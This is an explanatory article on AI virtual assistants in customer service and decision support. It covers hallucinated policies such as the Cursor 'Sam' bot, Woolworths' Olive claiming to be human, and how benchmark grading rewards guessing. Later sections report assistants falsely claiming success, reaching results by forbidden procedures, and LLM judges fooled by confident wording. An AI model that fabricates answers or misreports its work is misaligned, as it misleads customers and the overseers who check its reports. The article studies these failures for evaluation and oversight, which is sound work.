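# AI virtual assistants in customer service and decision support: how they fail, how people rely on them, and how they are overseen

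## What virtual assistants do in customer service and decision support

A virtual assistant is software that converses with a person to answer questions, give advice or carry out tasks. Shops, banks, airlines and phone companies use them on their websites and phone lines to serve customers. Hospitals, banks and call centres also give them to their staff, who ask for information or a second opinion before making a decision. The newer assistants run on a large language model, which has learned from a great deal of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write answers and call other software.

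### From scripts to language models

Conversational software is much older than language models. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, published in 1966, picked out key words in what a person typed and answered with ready-made phrases. Many company chatbots worked in much the same way for decades afterwards. *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), a report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes bots that use a decision tree or key words to select a prewritten reply. The customer picks from a menu (check a balance, make a payment) or types a sentence, which needs to contain a key word the bot recognizes. By 2023, all ten of the largest US commercial banks had a chatbot, and much of the industry still relied on the scripted kind.

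Scripted bots can fail when a customer doesn't use the expected wording. Someone trying to dispute a charge, for example, may get the same help page repeatedly. The CFPB received complaints from customers who got stuck in loops and couldn't reach a human, including one who expected a late fee because they couldn't find anyone to take a card payment due that day.

An assistant that runs on a large language model writes each reply anew, so it can handle odd phrasing or two requests in one message. But nobody at the organisation has read the reply before the customer does, and it may contain a hallucination, a plausible statement that is false or unsupported by the sources the assistant should rely on. Customers can tell when they are stuck in a menu, but a fluent wrong answer gives them no sign that it is wrong.

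### Two roles

In the service role, the assistant speaks or acts for an organisation in dealing with its customers. In the decision-support role, it advises a person who makes the decision, such as a physician choosing a treatment. The roles differ in who receives the output, so the same model might answer bank customers directly or supply scripts to financial advisers, as in a Morgan Stanley trial that the CFPB described.

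Customer service and decision support differ in who can catch an assistant's error before it does harm. A customer who asks about a refund rule usually doesn't know the rule, and the organisation may be held liable for a wrong answer, as Air Canada was in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A physician can use their training and what they see of the patient to reject bad advice. Physicians don't always do so, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence.

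Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), based on 9,251 responses, found that 19.2% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous twelve months, up from 12.2% a year earlier. Of those users, 28.2% had virtual agents or chatbots, or about 5% of all businesses. Customers probably encounter them more often than that suggests, because large firms are more likely to use them. Among AI users with 100 or more employees, the share was 50.5%. The category doesn't separate language-model assistants from simpler ones.

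In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of the US physicians who responded used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% also counts physicians who weren't sure which applications their practice offered. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. These figures are self-reported and include some software that isn't conversational, such as tools for billing codes.

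### One refund, step by step

In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a fictional online shop for testing assistants and published its policy and tools. They worked at Sierra, which sells customer-service assistants. Their test scores are long out of date, but later tests build on the same design, which shows the parts of an assistant clearly. One of the shop's invented customers, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle that cost $54.04.

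**The message and the instructions.** When Davis types a request, the software around the model combines it with the instructions, the shop's policy, a description of each available tool and the conversation so far, and sends the model one long text. The instructions come from the deployer, the organisation that provides the assistant to customers or staff, as distinct from the company that built the model. In this shop they are a few pages of ordinary English that require the assistant to establish who the customer is, help only that customer, and invent nothing. Problems can arise at this stage if the request is vague, the person typing is not Davis, or two of the deployer's rules conflict. The model may also fail to follow a rule, because most of the rules are only text.

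A small shop's policy fits into the assistant's instructions. Larger organisations usually need retrieval, which means searching their documents and adding the relevant passages to the model's input before it answers. The search may match words or compare numerical representations of meaning. For *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built a fictional bank with 698 documents, where the average task draws on 18.6 of them. In one case, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the assistant to freeze a card, but the card's rules and transaction history require the assistant to cancel it instead. An assistant that doesn't find the rule will wrongly freeze the card. The search can also return the rule for a different product, or an outdated rule that the deployer forgot to update.

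The model has no direct access to the shop's records, so it has to make a tool call, a request to other software, for tasks such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor to the first test, describes a cycle in which the assistant either sends a message or makes a tool call at each turn, then receives the customer's answer or the tool's output. For Davis, the first call finds a customer account from an email address, or from a name and postcode. The policy requires this identity check even when a customer volunteers an account number. A second call fetches the order. The assistant can skip the identity check, open the wrong order or misread the right one.

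The assistant has to check the order against the return policy. An order can be returned only once, and only after it has been delivered. The refund must go to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. The assistant may apply these rules incorrectly and refuse a valid return or grant an invalid one. Before it acts, it has to list what it is about to do and get an explicit "yes" from the customer.

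The assistant then calls the tool that submits the return, giving an order number, the items to return and a payment method. The shop's software enforces some rules. For example, it returns an error if the payment method isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules exist only as written instructions. The published code for the related exchange tool checks that the order exists, that it has arrived and that the replacement is in stock. It doesn't check that the customer agreed or that the person in the conversation owns the order. A wrong item number can therefore be accepted if it belongs to the same order.

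After a successful call, the order's status changes to "return requested" and Davis gets an email about sending the bottle back. An accurate reply from the assistant reports only that. Saying that the $54.04 is already on its way would go beyond what the records show. If the call had failed and the assistant had still said the return was complete, that would be a false success, which is a claim that a task is done when the records show it is not.

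In the design by Barres and colleagues, a log records every message, tool call and tool output. The order record alone shows little about what happened, because it looks the same whether or not Davis said yes. The log can show whether Davis agreed, if the deployer keeps a complete one and somebody reads it.

Escalation means passing a conversation or decision to a person. The shop's assistant has a tool for this, but its policy allows a transfer only when the request is outside what the assistant can do. A deployer could set a different rule, such as escalating refunds above a certain sum or transferring any customer who asks for a person. An assistant can escalate too late, not at all, or so often that it saves no work.

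### Four degrees of delegation

Davis's refund involved a good deal of delegation, which means letting the assistant make a decision or take an action that would otherwise be left to a person. Engineers were grading levels of delegation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment.

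The more recent *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Four levels are enough for service and advice.

| Degree | Service role | Decision-support role |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant informs | Explains the return policy to a customer | Summarises research on a drug for a physician |
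| The assistant recommends | Suggests a savings account that suits the customer | Proposes a diagnosis |
| The assistant acts after confirmation | Files a return once the customer says yes | Sends a drafted reply to a patient once the physician approves it |
| The assistant acts alone | Issues a travel voucher as compensation without asking anyone | Submits an insurance request that no clinician has reviewed |

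Feng and colleagues argue that the level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the system is. A deployer can require a very capable assistant to ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. They also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends partly on the tools a system has. A deployer worried about wrong refunds can limit the assistant's autonomy by requiring confirmation, or limit its agency by leaving out the refund tool.

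In customer service, the customer confirms the assistant's action, and the customer wants the money. Confirmation guards against a misunderstanding, such as the return of the wrong bottle, but it doesn't stop a refund that the policy forbids. If the assistant needs only the customer's word to act, nobody at the shop checks the action. A physician who approves a drafted reply, by contrast, is responsible for what it says.

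The lower degrees aren't automatically safe either. A customer may book a flight because of a wrong answer, even if the assistant makes no tool call.

Most businesses that use AI seem to keep people involved for now. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that 66% of firms using AI used it only to augment tasks. The figure covers all kinds of AI, so it is only a rough guide to how firms use virtual assistants.

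### Who sees and controls what

The **customer** sees the least of anyone involved. In the shop that Yao and colleagues built, customers can't see the assistant's tool calls, so they can't tell whether an answer came from the order record or the model made it up. But customers control some things that the assistant can't reach. In the phone-company test by Barres and colleagues, the assistant has to ask the customer to check whether the handset is in airplane mode, and then to turn airplane mode off.

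An employee who uses an assistant for decision support sees its advice alongside other evidence and can reject it. In customer service, employees may see nothing until a conversation reaches them. Depending on how the deployer has set up the handover, they may then get the full log, a summary, or only the customer's name.

The **deployer** has the most control over a particular assistant. It writes the instructions and the policy, chooses the documents and tools, and decides how much to delegate and when a person takes over. It can also read the logs. It usually can't inspect the model's inner workings or predict exactly how the model will respond to an unusual request.

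That behaviour comes largely from the **model developer**, which trains the model and shapes how it weighs competing instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" for conflicts between instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users. Anthropic likewise distinguishes between itself, operators who build on its models, and end users. Neither company writes a shop's return policy, and a developer would not normally have the order records needed to check whether a refund was correct.

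A **software supplier** often sits between the model's developer and the organisation deploying the assistant. It builds the search, the connections to the organisation's records and the log. Banks were buying chatbot technology before language models became common. The CFPB found that Kasisto provided chatbots for JPMorgan Chase and TD Bank, while Capital One had built its own. A deployer that buys the whole package may control little beyond the documents and the wording of the instructions, and may have to ask the supplier for the logs of its own customers' conversations.

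## Why assistants give false answers about policies, prices and facts

Suppose a shop accepts returns of sale items for 14 days, but its assistant tells a customer that she has 30 days to return a coat she bought on sale. The assistant may have found no document about sale items and given the period that shops usually allow. It may have found last year's policy, or misread the current one. It may have read the current policy correctly but missed the entry in her order that marks the coat as a sale item. Or it may have repeated an answer that someone at the shop wrote years ago for an older chatbot and forgot about.

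The same false answer can have different causes, and each needs a different fix. Improving the search won't help if the model misreads what it finds, and changing the model won't remove a false statement that an employee wrote. Logs often show the cause, but companies rarely publish them, so outsiders usually have to infer what went wrong.

### Guessing where the model has no knowledge

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a tool for programmers, found that it logged them out when they switched devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that customers who asked why got a reply from "Sam" that called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. eWeek quoted the email as saying that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription". Sam was a bot, and the policy did not exist. Some users reported cancelling their subscriptions. Co-founder Michael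 Truell corrected the answer on Reddit and, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, attributed the episode to a hallucination and a bug in how the software managed sessions.

The company was still investigating the bug, so there was probably no document explaining the logouts for the bot to retrieve. Many software companies limit the number of devices, so a device limit was a plausible explanation, and the bot gave it as fact. The bot should have said that support didn't know the cause and would find out.

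*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this kind of guess to the way developers train and grade models. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict text. With enough text, it rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns. It can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns, but it can still produce a date that looks right when the text doesn't contain the real one.

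To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing an answer with the easier job of judging one. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them errors picked at random. Any language model can sort the pile: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that the share of errors in what the model writes is at least

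2 × (share of the pile sorted wrongly) − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − δ.

A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is only about half a percent. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the training text, and pretraining tends to keep it small. That leaves roughly twice the sorting error, so a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will also write false ones.

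For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, because facts seen once give a good estimate of how many the model never saw. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the text contains no mistakes.

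A company's refund period, like an obscure person's birthday, may appear in the training text once or not at all, and the company may have changed it since. But the proof covers only models straight after pretraining, so it doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable. A model could avoid these errors altogether by saying "I don't know" to every hard question. Developers train their models further before release, partly to reduce false statements, so something must be causing the models to keep guessing.

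### How grading rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues attribute false answers to the tests used to evaluate language models. Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, so a model scores higher by guessing than by saying it doesn't know. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined were graded this way. Developers choose models and training methods partly by these scores, which favors models that guess.

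OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered nearly all of them and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. o4-mini scored two points higher on accuracy, the usual headline figure, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

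The proposed remedy is to charge for wrong answers. The test's designer picks a confidence threshold, t, and subtracts t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" still earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, it can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t.

For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should say that it doesn't know. At exactly 75%, both choices have the same expected score. With this penalty, o4-mini's SimpleQA results average about −2.0 points per question and gpt-5-thinking-mini's about −0.6, so the more cautious model scores higher.

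The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong answer about a bank fee does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the penalty should be 9 points, and the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The model answers each question twice and declines if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced wrong answers but also lowered every model's accuracy (Grok 4's fell from 49% to 36%), so a developer going by accuracy would leave it out. When the researchers added a scoring rule to each question, equivalent to losing one point for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised all four models' scores.

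Stating the stakes did less to improve the models' judgement of their own knowledge. They declined more questions as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better to decline every question. A deployer who instructs an assistant to "answer only if you are sure" may get fewer wrong answers, but on this evidence will probably still get some confident wrong ones.

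The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of the hallucination in current products comes from test scores, because developers also train against false statements in other ways.

### Missing, outdated and conflicting documents

Retrieval is the usual remedy for facts that the model never learned, but the assistant has to find the right passage first.

An assistant sometimes gives a false answer because it looks in the wrong place. In the fictional bank that Shi and colleagues built, a customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus. Many of the assistants assumed the customer meant credit cards and recommended several, although other kinds of account also had referral programmes. Poor searches and assumptions like this one made up about 23% of the failures. The choice of model also affects the search. With the same search software, Claude Opus 4.5 found 57%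 of the documents its tasks required, while GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off found 28%.

In a later update, Shi and colleagues compared the searches of weaker and stronger models. The weakest searched once at the start and relied on what they found, while the strongest searched again when the customer brought up something new, such as a medical emergency, that might call for a different procedure. But GPT-5.5 completed more tasks than GPT-5.2 with about half as many searches per task, because its searches were more specific.

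An assistant can also retrieve information that is out of date. Checks in early 2026 found that Olive, the assistant used by Australia's largest supermarket chain, Woolworths, sometimes gave different prices from the company's website, even for everyday groceries, OverSixty reported. Woolworths said it was looking into the problem. Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, offers a likely explanation in the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026). A language model has no access to current prices unless the deployer connects it to a live database, and a weak connection can leave it quoting old ones. If Gal is right, Woolworths needs to fix the connection, because a model that hallucinates less would still quote old prices.

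Two current documents can disagree, for example when a company changes its help page but not its internal procedure. If the search returns both, the model has to choose between them, and the text may not show which one applies. The deployer can settle this in advance. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes an assistant that T-Tech built to answer questions about its referral programme. Its document collection includes a map that records what each document covers and which one takes precedence.

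The false answers from New York City's chatbot for businesses are harder to explain. The Markup, a news outlet, reported in March 2024 that the bot had told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords that they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city. The bot was supposed to give official information, so it probably had access to the correct rules. It may have failed to find the right page, misinterpreted it, or relied on training data about other places.

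### Wrong answers from the right documents

*τ-Knowledge*, a test that Shi and colleagues published in March 2026, has 97 tasks, such as replacing a lost card or disputing a payment. The assistant normally searches the bank's documents itself. To measure how much retrieval can help, the researchers also tested it with exactly the documents each task required.

| Model | Tasks completed, best search method | Tasks completed, documents supplied |
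|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.7% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6% | 36.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.7% | 33.3% |

Even when given the right documents, the best model failed about 60% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on about 75% of its attempts when it did its own searching, so perfect retrieval would have prevented only about a fifth of those failures. For GPT-5.2, it would have prevented about a tenth.

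Retrieval is still necessary. With no documents, the models completed about 2% of the tasks on average, and two of the 97 tasks only checked that the assistant didn't invent an answer when the information was missing. Giving the model the whole library at once, with no search, was a poor substitute, with a best result of about 12%.

These figures measure task completion, not how often assistants give false answers. A task counts as completed only if the bank's records end up exactly right, after 9.5 tool calls on average, so an assistant could say nothing false and still fail. T-Tech's results are more relevant because its assistant only answers questions. Stoianov and colleagues measured the share of written answers that contained an unsupported or distorted statement or broke one of the company's rules for replies. When they gave GPT-5.5 the entire document collection instead of letting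 it search, that share went from 17.5% to 17.1%. When they gave an assistant trained by T-Tech the correct passages in place of its search results, the share went from 8.3% to 8.2%. T-Tech's collection has only 12 files, so finding the right passage was probably never the main difficulty there.

An assistant can give a wrong answer even when the model has the right text. One task in the bank test is to find the savings account that will earn a customer the most interest. Some documents advertise an extra rate for customers who also take out a certain credit card, but other accounts pay more without the card. Many assistants recommended the advertised combination anyway. Mistakes with products that depend on one another made up about 14.5% of the failures.

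Assistants can also have the correct rule and apply it wrongly to a particular customer. In one task, a bank automatically rejects requests for a higher credit limit while the customer has a dispute open. A customer asks for both a dispute and a higher limit in the same conversation, and many assistants handled the requests in the order they came, without noticing that the dispute would block the increase. In another task, the bank's system shows that a dispute is still under review, but the customer says the bank has approved everything and asks for the money. Many assistants accepted the customer's claim. At T-Tech, reviewers found that assistants sometimes confused the customer who sends an invitation with the friend who receives it, which can lead them to apply an accurate rule about bonuses to the wrong person.

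Shi and colleagues used language models to explain and group the failures. The four groups they describe cover slightly less than half of the failures, so the percentages are a rough guide.

Newer models do better. In the later update by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.5 led with 37.4%, though it completed only 20.6% of the tasks on all four attempts. On their older tests, which involve an airline, a shop and a phone company, leading models routinely completed more than 80%. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent ranking on the bank test, listed Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, then Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google either scored lower or weren't in the ranking, so 51.3% may understate what the best assistants can do.

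If the tasks are still comparable, the leading models now do better when they search for documents themselves than any model in the March test did when given the documents. Better searching alone can't explain that, so the models must also have improved at applying what they read, although they still fail about half of the time.

### Old scripts

Olive, an Australian supermarket's AI assistant, gave wrong prices, but its claims about having a mother got more attention. In February 2026, RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026) collected complaints from customers who had spoken to Olive on the phone. Olive asked one customer for a date of birth, then said its mother was born in the same year. Another customer's mother heard Olive insist that it was a real person and talk about remembering its mother's angry voice.

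Woolworths said that an employee had written several responses about birthdays years earlier to make Olive more personal, though they sound like typical hallucinations. Gal thinks that anything resembling a date of birth probably triggered a matching "fun fact" from an old decision tree. By 2026 a language model was running the rest of the conversation, so customers couldn't tell the old scripted lines from the newly generated ones.

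Woolworths removed the script after the complaints. Removing a script like this is easy once someone knows it exists, but finding it beforehand is harder. Tests of the language model alone won't reveal it, and tests of the whole assistant will reveal it only if someone happens to give a date of birth. A company that adds a language model to an older chatbot needs to review everything the older chatbot could say.

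### Citations and claim checks

Many assistants now cite the document behind an answer. This helps a reader who opens the document, such as a call-centre employee who knows roughly what the policy should be. But the document may be out of date or may not support the sentence that cites it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the chatbot's wrong answer included a link to the page with the correct rule.

In a claim check, which is more thorough, the software splits a reply into separate factual claims and looks for support for each one in the documents and the customer's records. "You have 30 days, and the refund will go to your card" contains two claims, and the return policy might support only one of them. The assistant can then remove or correct the unsupported claim before the customer sees it.

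Stoianov and colleagues used a checker of this kind on 2,760 old replies by T-Tech's human staff, which contained 8,680 factual claims. It found full support for 74.8% of the claims. The rest weren't necessarily false. About half of them concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete in the material available to the assistant, though the employee may well have seen them. A strict check can therefore block true statements, and its accuracy depends on the assistant's access to records. T-Tech also used the unsupported claims to identify gaps, then added missing rules to the documents and gave the assistant's tools access to more customer data.

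Asking a model to check its own work seems to help a little. GPT-5.5 drafted a reply, checked it for unsupported claims and broken rules, and then wrote a final version. This lowered the share of faulty answers from 17.5% to 15.8%, but the replies also met the customer's need slightly less often, in 82.9% of cases instead of 86.0%. One likely reason for the small gain is that a model that has misread a rule may misread it again when it checks.

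### Training on claim-level rewards

T-Tech also used claim checks to train an open model, Qwen3.6-27B. Companies often train an assistant to imitate past replies from their staff. But an employee may have looked up something the assistant can't see, and the assistant then learns to state such things without looking them up. Stoianov and colleagues instead had the model write replies to old conversations, scored each reply claim by claim, and adjusted the model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

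The core of the score is p × (0.3 + 0.7c), where p is the share of the reply's claims that the retrieved evidence supports, and c is the share of the employee's claims that the reply covers, counting only those the checker could verify. If three of a reply's four claims are supported and it covers half of the employee's verified claims, it scores 0.75 × 0.65, or about 0.49. Without the unsupported claim, it would score 0.65. A fully supported reply that covers nothing the employee said scores only 0.3, so the model can't do well just by avoiding claims that might be unsupported. The full score also includes a bonus for consulting the right documents and penalties for breaking the company's rules, missing the customer's need or being too long.

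For the main comparison, the researchers took 500 conversations that T-Tech's older bot had failed to handle. They used an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, to look for faulty answers.

| Assistant | Written answers with a fault | Requests that got a written answer | Cases where the response met the customer's need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B without extra training | 68.6% | 72.3% | 89.0% |
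| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 71.7% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B trained to imitate GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 60.2% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B trained on claim-level rewards | 8.6% | 88.9% | 71.5% |

The model trained on claim-level rewards made the fewest errors and answered the most requests, so its low error rate didn't come from declining to answer. But it was also the least likely to give customers what they needed, according to the judge.

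Stoianov and colleagues also tried other versions of the reward. When the reward counted only how much of the employee's verified content a reply covered, with no penalty for additions, 76.7% of the written answers had a fault. When it counted only how well the evidence supported the reply, 24.8% did. The first version is close to the grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise, because it rewards correct content and ignores false content, and it had the effect they would expect. Stoianov and colleagues weren't testing that theory, and they trained only one model on one subject, but their result is more direct evidence than a comparison of test scores.

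T-Tech then tested its assistants with real customers. Human assessors reviewed 800 conversations from each of the two trained models and found unsupported claims in 5.0% of the imitating model's answers and 0.6% of the other's. These rates are much lower than the LLM judge's, partly because the judge also counted broken rules and assessed only requests that the older bot had failed to handle. In an eight-day randomised trial, the new assistant closed 80.8% of conversations without human help, compared with 63.3% for the older bot, which followed fixed procedures. The share of customers who came back within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, so the assistant probably wasn't just ending conversations early. Reviewers still found at least one error in 9.3% of its conversations, compared with 25.9% for the older bot.

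These results are good, but the assistant's job is narrow. It covers one referral programme in one language, and it can look things up but can't change an account. The trial also compared complete systems, so some of the improvement may come from the better documents and tools. The reward counts a claim as supported if it matches the company's records, so an assistant trained this way would still repeat an outdated price from those records.

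## Broken rules and false reports of success when assistants act

T-Tech's assistant can look up a referral bonus but can't pay one. When a deployer gives an assistant tools to issue refunds, cancel bookings or file disputes, the assistant's mistakes can change things outside the conversation. A customer who gets a wrong answer about a cancellation fee can still check it before cancelling. If the assistant cancels the wrong flight, the customer loses the seat, and the airline may have sold it to someone else before anyone notices.

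The mistake may also be hard to notice from the conversation, because customers usually can't see the tool calls. The message "Your refund is on its way" looks the same whether the assistant issued the refund, tried and got an error, or never tried.

### Claiming success after a failure

A false report of success can do more harm than an admitted failure, because the customer doesn't know to ask for a person. A customer told "you're all set" will wait for a refund that nobody has issued.

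Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for false reports of success in 9,876 published runs of *τ²-Bench*, a test by Barres and colleagues in which assistants serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The runs came from eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A run fails if its final records differ from those a correct run would leave, and 1,730 runs failed. Advani sorted these failures by the wording of the assistant's last message. Phrases such as "has been processed" counted as a claim of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer counted as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of wording, or neither, counted as ambiguous.

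| Setting | Runs | Failed runs | False success (share of failures) | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Shop | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Phone company | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

Roughly one conversation in ten ended with a false claim of success at the airline and the shop, compared with about one in 270 at the phone company. The phone company's simulated customer has the handset and can see whether the data connection works, so the customer may correct a false claim in the next message. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because the phone-company tasks differ from the others in other ways too and produced just 15 false successes. If it is right, deployers could reduce the harm by giving customers their own way to check, such as a confirmation email sent by the order system rather than the model.

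False reports of success made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in the runs Advani inspected, it tended to explain why an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

Sorting failed runs by wording doesn't show whether the assistant did what it claimed. A run fails if the records are wrong in any way, so when the assistant says "Your return has been submitted," it may have filed a real return for the wrong item or no return at all. In either case the customer leaves believing that the problem is solved. The percentages are therefore best read as estimates of how often a failed run ends with a confident claim of success. Human reviewers agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200 failed runs, but the sample left out the ambiguous ones.

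Advani also ran a check that doesn't depend on wording. In AppWorld, a test in which models use personal apps such as email and payments, some assistants file a status of "success" or "fail" when they finish. In 75.8% of the failed runs with a status, the assistant had filed "success". The models date from 2024, so the figure is out of date, but the result makes it less likely that word-matching created the whole pattern.

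### Why LLM judges missed it

Companies can't have people read every conversation, so many use an LLM as a judge. Advani gave five judge models a sample of 295 runs and asked whether the assistant had completed the task. Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The highest score was 0.64, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 after Advani removed the assistant's last message. With the message left in and the test's list of correct actions added, the same model scored 0.63.

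The judges seem to have taken confident wording as evidence that the work was done. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated failed runs 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete when the ending was confident than when it was honest.

Much simpler software did better than the judges. Advani trained text classifiers that count the words and word pairs in a run and learn from labelled examples which ones go with false success. They scored about 0.83 on tasks that weren't in the training examples. The classifiers had learned from runs with known results, while the judges had to go by whether a run sounded finished. A classifier given everything except the last message did almost as well as one given only the last message, so the signs of false success weren't confined to the phrases Advani had used for the labels.

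Advani reports that if reviewers could read only 10% of conversations, the classifier would find 72% of the false successes and the best judge 13%. This comparison favors the classifier because the published false alarm rates imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in its trial but nearly half of those in the judge's. When nearly half of the runs are false successes, even a perfect judge could find only about a fifth of them by flagging 10% of runs. The scores of 0.83 for the classifier and 0.64 for the judge are a fairer comparison because they don't depend on how common false successes are, and the classifier still does better.

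But it isn't good enough to work alone, because half of the runs it flagged were false alarms. A classifier trained on the airline's runs and tested on the shop's, or the reverse, scored only about 0.69, so a company would need its own labelled examples. The judges were older models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

For high-stakes actions, Advani recommends checking the run directly against the records. If the assistant is about to tell Mei Davis that it has refunded $54.04, software can first look for that refund in the records, and the result won't depend on how confident the message sounds.

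### Right results by forbidden routes

Comparing a claim with the records won't catch an assistant that gets the right result in the wrong way. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments. A customer tells the bank that a cash machine paid out $60 but took $100 from the account. The bank may require the customer to confirm this by letter, but it must say so when the customer reports the error and give the address. If two assistants file the same dispute and only one mentions the letter, the bank's records are identical, but one customer doesn't know to send one.

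Yu and colleagues call the run without the notice a false-pass because it reaches the right result but breaks a required procedure. Their test has 120 tasks in six regulated fields and 53 rules, most of them drawn from regulations. A program checks things like the order of steps, and an LLM judge checks the wording for problems such as a missing notice or a promise the company can't keep. A run has to pass every check that applies to it.

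Seven models attempted each task once. Of the 840 runs, 69.3% reached the right result, but only 13.8% also followed the required process. False-passes, which reached the right result but broke a rule, made up 55.5% of all runs and about four in five apparent successes.

| Field | Right result | Right result and right process |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| Government benefits | 84.3% | 4.3% |
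| Insurance | 80.7% | 17.9% |
| Utilities | 75.7% | 26.4% |
| Telecommunications | 67.1% | 26.4% |
| Healthcare | 13.6% | 2.1% |

A bank that looked only at its records would think these assistants were nearly perfect, and might choose the wrong model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached the right result more often than GPT-5.4 (77.5% of runs against 64.2%), but did so while following the process less often (13.3% against 20.8%).

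The standard is harsh because one minor fault fails a run, and the assistants had policy instructions but not the full marking scheme. Some of the rules aren't law. In the insurance tasks, for example, company procedure requires the assistant to read a summary of the policy before it checks whether the caller may report a claim, and 47 of the 466 false passes broke this rule. Software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed how the researchers had turned regulations into checks.

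The LLM judge alone identified 329 of the false passes, so its accuracy matters. An expert who reviewed 120 runs agreed with 83 of the judge's 87 verdicts that a run had broken the process, and found ten violations the judge had missed. The researchers had used the same runs to refine the judge, which probably makes it seem more accurate than it is. Even so, it would have to be far less accurate than this to account for the gap between 69.3% and 13.8%. In a separate analysis of the older *τ-bench*, cited by Advani, Cao and colleagues found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of reported successes.

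### What a confirmation step can guarantee

In the fictional shop where Mei Davis returned her bottle, the assistant was supposed to get a "yes" before acting, but the software didn't enforce this. Yu and colleagues let their assistant draft an action but gave it no tool to submit it. The assistant shows the draft to the customer, and other software submits it only if the customer confirms it and details such as the transaction and the amount match.

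The researchers compared this control with direct submission by GPT-5.4 on the same 120 tasks. With the control, 20.8% of runs had both the right result and the right process, compared with 0.8% without it. However, the scoring counted direct submission as a violation in itself. When the researchers dropped every check on how the assistant submitted an action, direct submission scored 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the remaining gap.

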